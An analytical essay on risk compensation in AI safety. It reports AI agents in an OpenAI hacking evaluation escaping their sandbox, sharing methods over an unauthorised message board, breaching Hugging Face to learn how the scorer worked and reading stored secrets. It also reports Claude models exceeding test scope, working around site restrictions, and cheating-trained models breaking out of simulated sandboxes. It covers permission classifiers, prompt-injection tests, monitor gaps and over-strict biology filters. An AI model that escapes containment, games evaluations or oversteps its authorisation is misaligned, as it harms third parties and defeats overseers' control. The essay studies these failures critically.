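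On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Business customers could wait, but *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes a late September version that extended the default to everyone. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It has since tightened one setting, the default for Claude Code runs inside scripts, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, these runs now start in manual mode by default and refuse any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it.

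Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. For users who had written such rules, the new default restored a check they had given up. The company Gusto adopted auto mode for this reason, after prompt fatigue had been pushing its engineers to bypass permissions altogether.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

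Claude Code's classifier did less well in an independent test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave agents routine jobs such as deleting old files, where only some of the files were the user's to delete. The classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-bounds actions and blocked 19 of the 52 allowed ones. The equivalent checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-bounds actions.

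The results differ from Anthropic's 89% because the tasks were different. Anthropic planted plainly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues tested commands that looked normal but broke a rule the user's request usually did not mention. In a repeat of the test, the classifier missed 16 of 24 actions. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, it missed 2 of the same 24. When they gave the agents the rules from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

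A user who has read that auto mode catches 89% of dangerous commands may give it vague tasks on which it catches fewer than half. This would be risk compensation based on an overestimate of the catch rate. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that even by Anthropic's figure, it fails to block 11% of dangerous commands.

### The same models with and without the classifier

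Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it will read. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks, ten times each, on several models. Trajectory Labs ran the attacks with and without the extra review, so the results show roughly how much protection came from the model and how much from the safeguard.

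| System tested | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The review mode in Codex stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifier in Claude Code had almost nothing to stop, since only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded without it. A user could reasonably infer that the classifier adds little protection against these attacks and switch to bypass mode.

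That conclusion would be risky. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often. The tests also covered only hijacking by outsiders. Bypass mode would remove the check on an agent that deletes the wrong files while trying to help, and users' instructions are often too vague to prevent that. A low failure rate in one kind of test can lead people to drop a safeguard that they need for something else.

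Auto mode also weakens one protection that comes from the model's alignment training. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In the February data, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But auto mode is designed to nudge the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. The classifier may stop a dangerous action that results from a misunderstanding, but a question could have cleared up the misunderstanding first.

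### Whether people then delegated more

Total harm depends on the number of sessions as well as the rate of harm per session, so a lower rate does not guarantee less harm. In Anthropic's flagged sessions, the rate was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. If those rates held generally, users could run about 2.6 times as many sessions in auto mode before the number of harmful sessions matched the number under manual approval. The table starts from 100 manual sessions, 6.3 of them harmful.

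| Sessions in auto mode | Harmful sessions | Offset share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 125 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 0.62 |
| 263 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 9.6 | 1.8 |

Business and team users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, which is the best available measure of growth in exposure. If exposure grew by the same amount, the increase offset only about 15% of the safety gain. But pull requests measure finished work, and an agent may take many more actions, or more consequential ones, per pull request. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight, when presumably nobody is watching. The users who adopted auto mode may also have already been more productive.

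Other signs of growth came too early for auto mode to have caused them. The longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, two months before auto mode appeared. They then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. In a later analysis of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

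The break-even figure is only a rough guide, mainly because flagged sessions are a selected sample. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto ones. At Anthropic's rates, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse even before users delegated more. If the systems flagged fewer auto sessions than manual ones, auto mode would be better than the comparison suggests. Determining which mode is safer requires knowing how many sessions were run and flagged in each mode, as well as the rates among flagged sessions.

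Users also chose their own mode. Some may keep manual approval for live systems, where a mistake does more damage, and use auto mode for experiments, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic, which graded the sessions with a model, also sells a product that becomes more valuable when people can leave it running. Anthropic's planted-command experiment avoids self-selection and gives a much higher threshold. People let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so exposure would have to grow almost eightfold to cancel the benefit. The threshold could be far lower for the subtler errors that Yang and colleagues tested, because nobody has measured how well people would have caught them.

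### Trust, fatigue and convenience

People could loosen their oversight because they trust the model, are tired of prompts, or want to do something else while the agent works. Only the first reason would mean that better alignment is weakening the safeguards.

Some direct evidence of trust comes from the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Inside Anthropic, employees' average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But an employee who steps in less because the agent makes fewer mistakes is not necessarily being less careful. And because success on hard tasks measures skill, even real trust may have little to do with alignment.

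Trust explains other findings less well. Users who reject 39% of plans do not trust the model blindly. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. If trust were the main cause, knowing of a problem should have made developers more careful. Heavier users hear of more problems and face more prompts, which could explain the gap, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

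Fatigue explains the decline within Anthropic's experimental sessions, but not why a quarter of sessions begin in bypass mode, before any prompt has appeared. Those users may remember the fatigue from earlier sessions, or may just want to let the agent work unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that launched the feature, gives convenience as one reason for it, since a user who has to approve actions manually can't start a large task "and walk away". One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that the tool "defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds.

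People also relax one safeguard because they have another. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% were more willing when safeguards limited risky actions. This is often sensible, since a sandbox reduces the damage an agent can do.

Yan's experiment comes closest to testing whether an added protection makes people less careful. Before the simulated day began, one group wrote standing rules for whether the assistant could do things like spend money always, never or only with permission. They mostly chose to be asked, and when asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who had written no rules. Part of that gap arises because "never" rules had already blocked the actions people disliked most. But even counting those automatic blocks, the group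 with rules stopped 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the group without.

Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan could not identify the cause, because the two designs also differed in other ways. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the people with rules saw fewer prompts. A third group had a model that handled the harmless-looking actions and passed the rest to them. They answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but were no more careful, approving 46.1% of the unwanted actions.

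A developer could separate the effects of trust in alignment, fatigue and convenience by varying them one at a time and planting dangerous commands to see which users notice. It could test trust by randomly assigning users one of two equally skilled models, one of which oversteps its instructions less often, and keeping the prompts the same. If users of the better-behaved model missed more of the planted commands, alignment would be making them less careful. The developer could test fatigue by changing the number of prompts but not the model, and convenience by varying how long users must wait at the screen between prompts.

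Anthropic may already have the data to measure the effect on exposure. For several weeks after 14 August, individual and team accounts had auto mode by default while business accounts did not. Comparing how much each group's use changed over those weeks would largely avoid the problem that cautious and careless users choose different modes. The two groups do different work, so the company would need to check that their use had been growing at similar rates before that date. It would also need to grade a random sample of all sessions for harm, including those its safety systems never flagged.

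## The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

Developers also choose which safeguards to run around their own models during testing. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was relying mainly on the isolation and was not running most of the safeguards it puts around its products. It may have neglected them because it trusted the isolation, which would be risk compensation.

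### What happened

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They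 ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The METR and Redwood investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that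 the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a day after an internal security alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

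### Which protections were missing

OpenAI had turned some protections off on purpose and had never applied others to this kind of work.

| Protection | During the test | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals of hacking requests | Reduced | To measure full capability |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | Off | To measure full capability |
| The system prompt, software and action review used in products | Absent | OpenAI had not extended product safeguards to all internal tests |
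| Monitors that read the model's reasoning | Not running | Monitoring had concentrated on other work |
| Sandbox and network limits | On | |
| General security monitoring of the network | On | |

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the test was about hacking. This is a good reason to reduce refusals and switch off classifiers. A model that refuses to hack gets a low score, and a developer who relies on that score may release a dangerous model with too little protection.

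Measuring an agent's full skill is a poor reason to go without monitors. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not change what the agent can do, so the score stays the same unless somebody stops the run. OpenAI now requires such monitoring on tests like this one and has since run a similar test with its safeguards set to observe but not block. Clear limits in the prompt should not interfere with measurement either, since an agent can show its full skill on the systems it has permission to attack. OpenAI has not published the prompt it used, as Forlini notes, so outsiders cannot tell what limits it set.

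Alignment was also weaker than in a released product. OpenAI lists safety training and classifiers among the production protections that research work often lacks. It also found that during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Some received rewards after doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour. In terms of the earlier formula, the share of harmful attempts was high and there were few safeguards to catch them, so preventing harm depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

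### How much the missing safeguards would have helped

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's products (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions). If each agent had decided independently whether to attack, a 100-fold drop would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven. But the agents shared what they found, and hundreds reused methods that one of them had discovered. Seven attackers might therefore have done much of the same damage, though so few might never have found each other.

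OpenAI also concluded that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make these monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the ones it had in early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the agents continue after an alert in June.

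The action-review system OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. All of these estimates come from OpenAI's tests of its own systems. The METR and Redwood investigation was not meant to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

Even if the estimates are somewhat too high, going without these safeguards gave up a lot of protection. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts to break into outside systems, and the other safeguards would let 10 succeed without a sandbox. Adding a sandbox that independently stops 99% of attempts should reduce the 10 to 0.1. If the developer drops the other safeguards because it has the sandbox, 10 succeed again, and the offset share is 1. If the models are also better at escaping than the developer thinks, and the sandbox stops only 95% of attempts, 50 succeed, which is more than the 10 that would have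 succeeded with the other safeguards and no sandbox.

### Did trust in the sandbox cause the gap?

There is some evidence that the sandbox influenced OpenAI's decision to remove refusals and classifiers. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and had tested the sandbox beforehand. It is unlikely to have told models with reduced refusals to practise hacking on an open network. Measurement gave OpenAI a motive to remove the safeguards, and the sandbox made removing them seem acceptable. The measurement explanation is compatible with risk compensation, because a motive is one of Hedlund's conditions for compensation.

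OpenAI's choice of what to monitor also fits risk compensation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, judging risk partly by whether a capable model had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A test inside a sandbox with no internet access would presumably have ranked lower. If that is why nobody monitored the agents' reasoning, trust in the sandbox weakened another protection, even though nobody switched a monitor off.

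A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, is evidence against the idea that evaluators switch safeguards off because they trust isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge with the cyber safeguards off, even though it had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At least for AISI, the wish to measure full capability was apparently enough reason to switch the safeguards off without a strong barrier in place.

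A simpler explanation for the missing monitors is that OpenAI may never have got round to extending them to these evaluations. Its technical report describes monitoring focused on internal coding and not on research, while its blog posts also mention many training runs. None of these accounts describes monitoring that once covered these evaluations and later stopped. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors, which would also be a reason to leave some work unmonitored, even if the sandbox were mediocre.

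Anthropic had a similar gap. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It also concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Risk compensation could explain this reliance on one layer, but so could a delay in adding a second.

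The case for risk compensation is therefore reasonable for the refusals and classifiers, which OpenAI deliberately traded for a more accurate test when isolation seemed to make that safe. The case is weaker for the reasoning monitors, which would have caught the most without making the test less accurate.

OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this. The approvals for the ExploitGym runs may show whether anyone gave the sandbox as a reason to go without monitors. OpenAI could also compare how it monitored research with and without web access. If it monitored the same model more closely when the model could reach the web, it was probably substituting isolation for monitoring. If it monitored neither kind of research, cost or neglect is a more likely explanation. If monitoring coverage shrank after engineers had validated the sandbox, that would be strong evidence of compensation. The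 METR and Redwood investigators studied the agents' behaviour and did not examine how OpenAI had chosen its safeguards. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

### Warning signs and the Challenger launches

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the breach, even without monitors on their reasoning.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
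| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with some weaknesses fixed and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
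| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face |

One possible explanation is normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI companies.

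In the years before the Challenger accident, engineers had seen and documented hot gas eroding the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, NASA took this as further evidence that the damage was tolerable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times. By January 1986, anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, whereas engineers had originally had to show that it was safe. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

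A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time. Barkett and colleagues call trust in such a record false assurance from prior success, and they identify three other mechanisms that lead organisations to drift. Production pressure makes safety checks look like delays. Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who could act on it, because large organisations divide up their work. Independent oversight erodes as regulators and companies grow closer. Organisations can drift in these ways without anyone knowingly gambling; the managers who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe.

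Structural secrecy fits the OpenAI incident best. One team saw the unauthorised messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the problem as a break-in and made real repairs, but did not see it as a sign that the models would look for another way out. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies investigate strange model behaviour as a signal in its own right rather than treat it as a familiar kind of risk.

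The rest of the comparison is looser. At NASA, many of the same people saw the same damage over several years and grew used to it. The warnings at OpenAI came within about six weeks and reached different people, who could not have grown used to warnings that only others received. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, since security staff see many alerts that come to nothing. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases from well-documented disasters and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same drift ends in failure.

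Normalization and risk compensation can lead to the same decision for different reasons. On 27 June, the on-call staff may have let the run continue because earlier odd behaviour had done no harm, which would be normalization. They may instead have trusted the sandbox to contain the agents, which would be closer to risk compensation. They may also have expected strange network activity from a hacking test. OpenAI has not published their reasons, although a few lines from that day's incident log might be the most direct evidence available.

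Anthropic found a similar problem in its training, where it recurred more often. Its automated monitors flagged training tasks that a model could cheat on, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have tired of flags as Claude Code users tire of permission prompts, though Anthropic does not give the reviewers' reasons either.

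### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and its alignment training at the same time. It restricted access to the research model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Meanwhile, it moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

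The new safeguards include stricter sandboxes and several independent limits on network access. In its technical report, OpenAI advises against assuming that any single control is "fully robust". Reasoning monitors must now cover all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues describe at NASA, because the people who want to continue must now show that it is safe. If this rule had applied in June and the alert had counted as severe, the staff on call would have needed evidence that it was false to let the agents continue.

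On the alignment side, OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible. It is also training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports early results from Astra, OpenAI's next model. In a simulation built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the simulation around the incident and also trained its models against the behaviours that led to it, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

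Although Astra behaved better, OpenAI kept its monitors and decided to run them on Astra in its products as well, writing that they "cannot replace good alignment". So in the weeks after the incident, neither protection led OpenAI to weaken the other. This is unsurprising after a frightening failure, which makes every protection look more valuable, and some people argue that such incidents sustain safety spending. The case doesn't show what a developer does when one protection improves and nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI hopes that future models will be so well aligned that the monitors never trigger. If that happens, the monitors will seem as unnecessary as Claude Code's classifier did in the prompt-injection tests, and the temptation to save money by removing them will be much stronger than it was in August.

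### Anthropic cuts off the live internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

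Misplaced trust in the barrier may have weakened the models' caution in these cases. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. When it came across real systems, it may have still believed they were part of the exercise. In its preliminary assessment, Anthropic also blames the models for motivated reasoning and for recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal. But it now advises evaluators to tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it cannot. That instruction still applies if the barrier fails.

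*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 19 August 2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This is an unusually direct example of a developer citing its safeguards as a reason to keep going, and it may be a sound reason if the safeguards work. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as well as its hacking evaluations. Before resuming those evaluations, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

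Anthropic also tested how much alignment training matters when a barrier is weak. It trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded or allowed cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. A better sandbox would have contained the damage without reducing the model's tendency to cause it.

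In October Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic cut off access even though it judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

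The suspension limits the harm a model can do in a test, whatever its alignment. But Anthropic also learns less about how its models behave on real websites, where its customers will use them. The company also becomes more dependent on isolation, which had failed at OpenAI through unknown software flaws and in Anthropic's cases through a configuration mistake. Anthropic's August rules for hacking tests require live monitoring and explicit limits in the prompt even when a sandbox has no internet connection. If its staff follow those rules, the suspension adds a layer of protection. Anthropic could check whether they do by comparing how closely it monitored its evaluations before and after it cut the internet connection. A drop in monitoring for the same models and tests would be good evidence that trust in isolation makes people less careful.

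## Release rules that let safeguards unlock stronger models

In the Claude Code and OpenAI cases, it is hard to tell whether a protection led people to take more risk, but many companies make the link openly when they release new models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities to look for and which protections those capabilities require. Under the best-known frameworks, a company may release a more dangerous model once it has adequate safeguards.

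### From threshold to release

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this version defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plan and recommends what every developer should be able to show.

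| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What any developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| AI could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, attack testing and security controls | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI could replace the rare experts needed to make new types | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | The same for well-funded teams |
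| AI has wide access to sensitive systems and could plausibly sabotage them | Regular reports on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI could automate or greatly speed up research | Logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and security research | Even state-backed users and malicious insiders gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one itself |

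If tests show that a new model crosses the first threshold, Anthropic applies the planned protections, estimates the remaining risk, and judges whether the benefits justify it. Without the classifiers, that risk might be too high to justify a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and report it to the board.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Adequate safeguards can therefore allow OpenAI to continue training a model as well as to release it.

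Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development.

### Whether alignment evidence can replace safeguards

Anthropic's policy lets stronger safeguards make up for weaker alignment, and vice versa, though Anthropic has no formula for the exchange. To show that an AI system will not commit sabotage, a developer can combine restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of the model's capabilities, and evidence that it does not tend to deceive people. A developer with stronger evidence of one kind needs less of the others.

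Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in every context. If they did, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its mitigations would prevent a catastrophe. It is more confident in its mitigations against misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. Its argument about the worst kind of misalignment therefore depends mostly on evidence that the models are aligned.

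Stronger alignment evidence could make up for weaker mitigations, and vice versa. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and the mitigations would work 60% of the time. The chance of an unprevented catastrophe is then 0.4%. If better alignment evidence cut the 1% to 0.5%, the mitigations would need to work only 20% of the time to keep that chance at 0.4%. If worse evidence raised the 1% to 5%, they would need to work 92% of the time.

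This exchange is more limited for weapons. Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, no matter how reliably the model itself refuses. Its recommendation to other developers is looser. Any restrictions on the model's behaviour that are hard to get around would meet it, so a developer could try to use trained refusals.

Alignment evidence may also become less reliable as models improve. At the research threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind their own risk assessments and be able to manipulate it. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. A developer that had dropped safeguards because of earlier alignment tests would need to reconsider that decision.

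Trust in the user can also replace a safeguard. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described vetting as a "compensating control" for partners whose work needed looser safeguards. It has since built two versions of its strongest model around this idea.

### One model, two releases

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners working on defensive cybersecurity. In June 2026, it launched Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as a model of the same class "made safe for general use". In November, it released the current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's safeguards allow the company to make it "available to all users".

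| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Who can use it | Paying subscribers and developers | Organisations that pass a review of their cybersecurity or life sciences work |
| Safeguards in biology and cybersecurity | Strict | More permissive |
| Score on a test of scientific research | 74.6% | 75.3% |

When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged cybersecurity requests normally go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The safeguards lowered Fable's score on the scientific research test by less than one percentage point.

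Anthropic tests for dangerous capability with Mythos because Fable's stricter safeguards could hide what the model can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of a biology exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded from the model's limits, not from the classifiers, that the model had not crossed the second weapons threshold.

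Fable's safety in cybersecurity, by contrast, depends heavily on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It says the safeguards keep Fable 5 from offering attackers any such unique ability.

Both versions have the same weights, so alignment cannot explain why only one is open to the public. Anthropic judges the risk from misalignment to be "low" for both. Fable is the clearest example in AI of a safeguard increasing exposure, because Anthropic gives the safeguards as its reason for the wider release.

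Whether the release raised or lowered total risk depends partly on how many people gained access and how many attackers the classifier stops. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users wants to do serious harm. A group of 1,000 unvetted users would include 0.1 such people on average, and a group of 10 million would include 1,000. A classifier would have to stop 99.99% of those 1,000 to keep the number who succeed at 0.1. A less effective classifier would still leave the public safer than releasing Mythos to everyone would, but not safer than keeping the model private. Anthropic's case for release therefore rests partly on the claim that a blocked attacker gets nothing from Fable that other models do not already provide.

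Anthropic has also loosened Fable 5's safeguards since the first launch. At first, asking the model "What is protein?" could send a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

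We can't tell from the size of the cut how much protection was lost. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 requests a week, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500. If those include all 20, the change loses no protection and helps thousands of biologists. If the new classifier misses five of the 20, a quarter of the protection is lost. To measure the loss, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same dangerous requests.

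### Keeping risk at an accepted level

Suppose a company will release any model that it expects to cause no more than 10 serious misuses a year. With a classifier that stops 90% of attempts, it can release a model that attracts 100 attempts a year. If the classifier improves to 99%, it can release one that attracts 1,000, and at 99.9%, one that attracts 10,000. The company still expects 10 misuses each time because it has used each improvement entirely to release a more capable model, so the offset share is 1.

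A release rule with a risk limit resembles Wilde's theory that drivers keep their risk at a personal target. But Wilde's drivers also take more risk when they feel too safe, whereas the rule does not require a company below its limit to take more. The company may have no stronger model ready, or customers may not want one, though competition gives it a reason to use the whole allowance.

The defence of such a rule is that safety standards are supposed to work this way. An engineer with stronger steel can build a longer bridge that is as safe as the old one, and few people would say the engineer wasted the steel. If the accepted risk is low, people gain a more useful model and face little risk. A limit on risk can also keep safety work from backfiring. When safety work doubled, Trammell's lab tripled its capability and made a catastrophe more likely. If a regulator had held the risk at its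 earlier level, the lab could only have doubled its capability.

The defence holds only if the company measures risk accurately. If the classifier in the example stops 95% of attempts instead of the expected 99%, the model that attracts 1,000 attempts is misused 50 times instead of 10. Measurement errors also tend to make release more likely. A company that tests many models and releases those that pass will release some dangerous ones whose risk it has underestimated. It will also hold back some safe ones whose risk it has overestimated, but only the first mistake harms the public.

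In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz thinks these judgments are usually right but describes them as a matter of "vibes". He wants Anthropic to state what result would have triggered the second weapons threshold.

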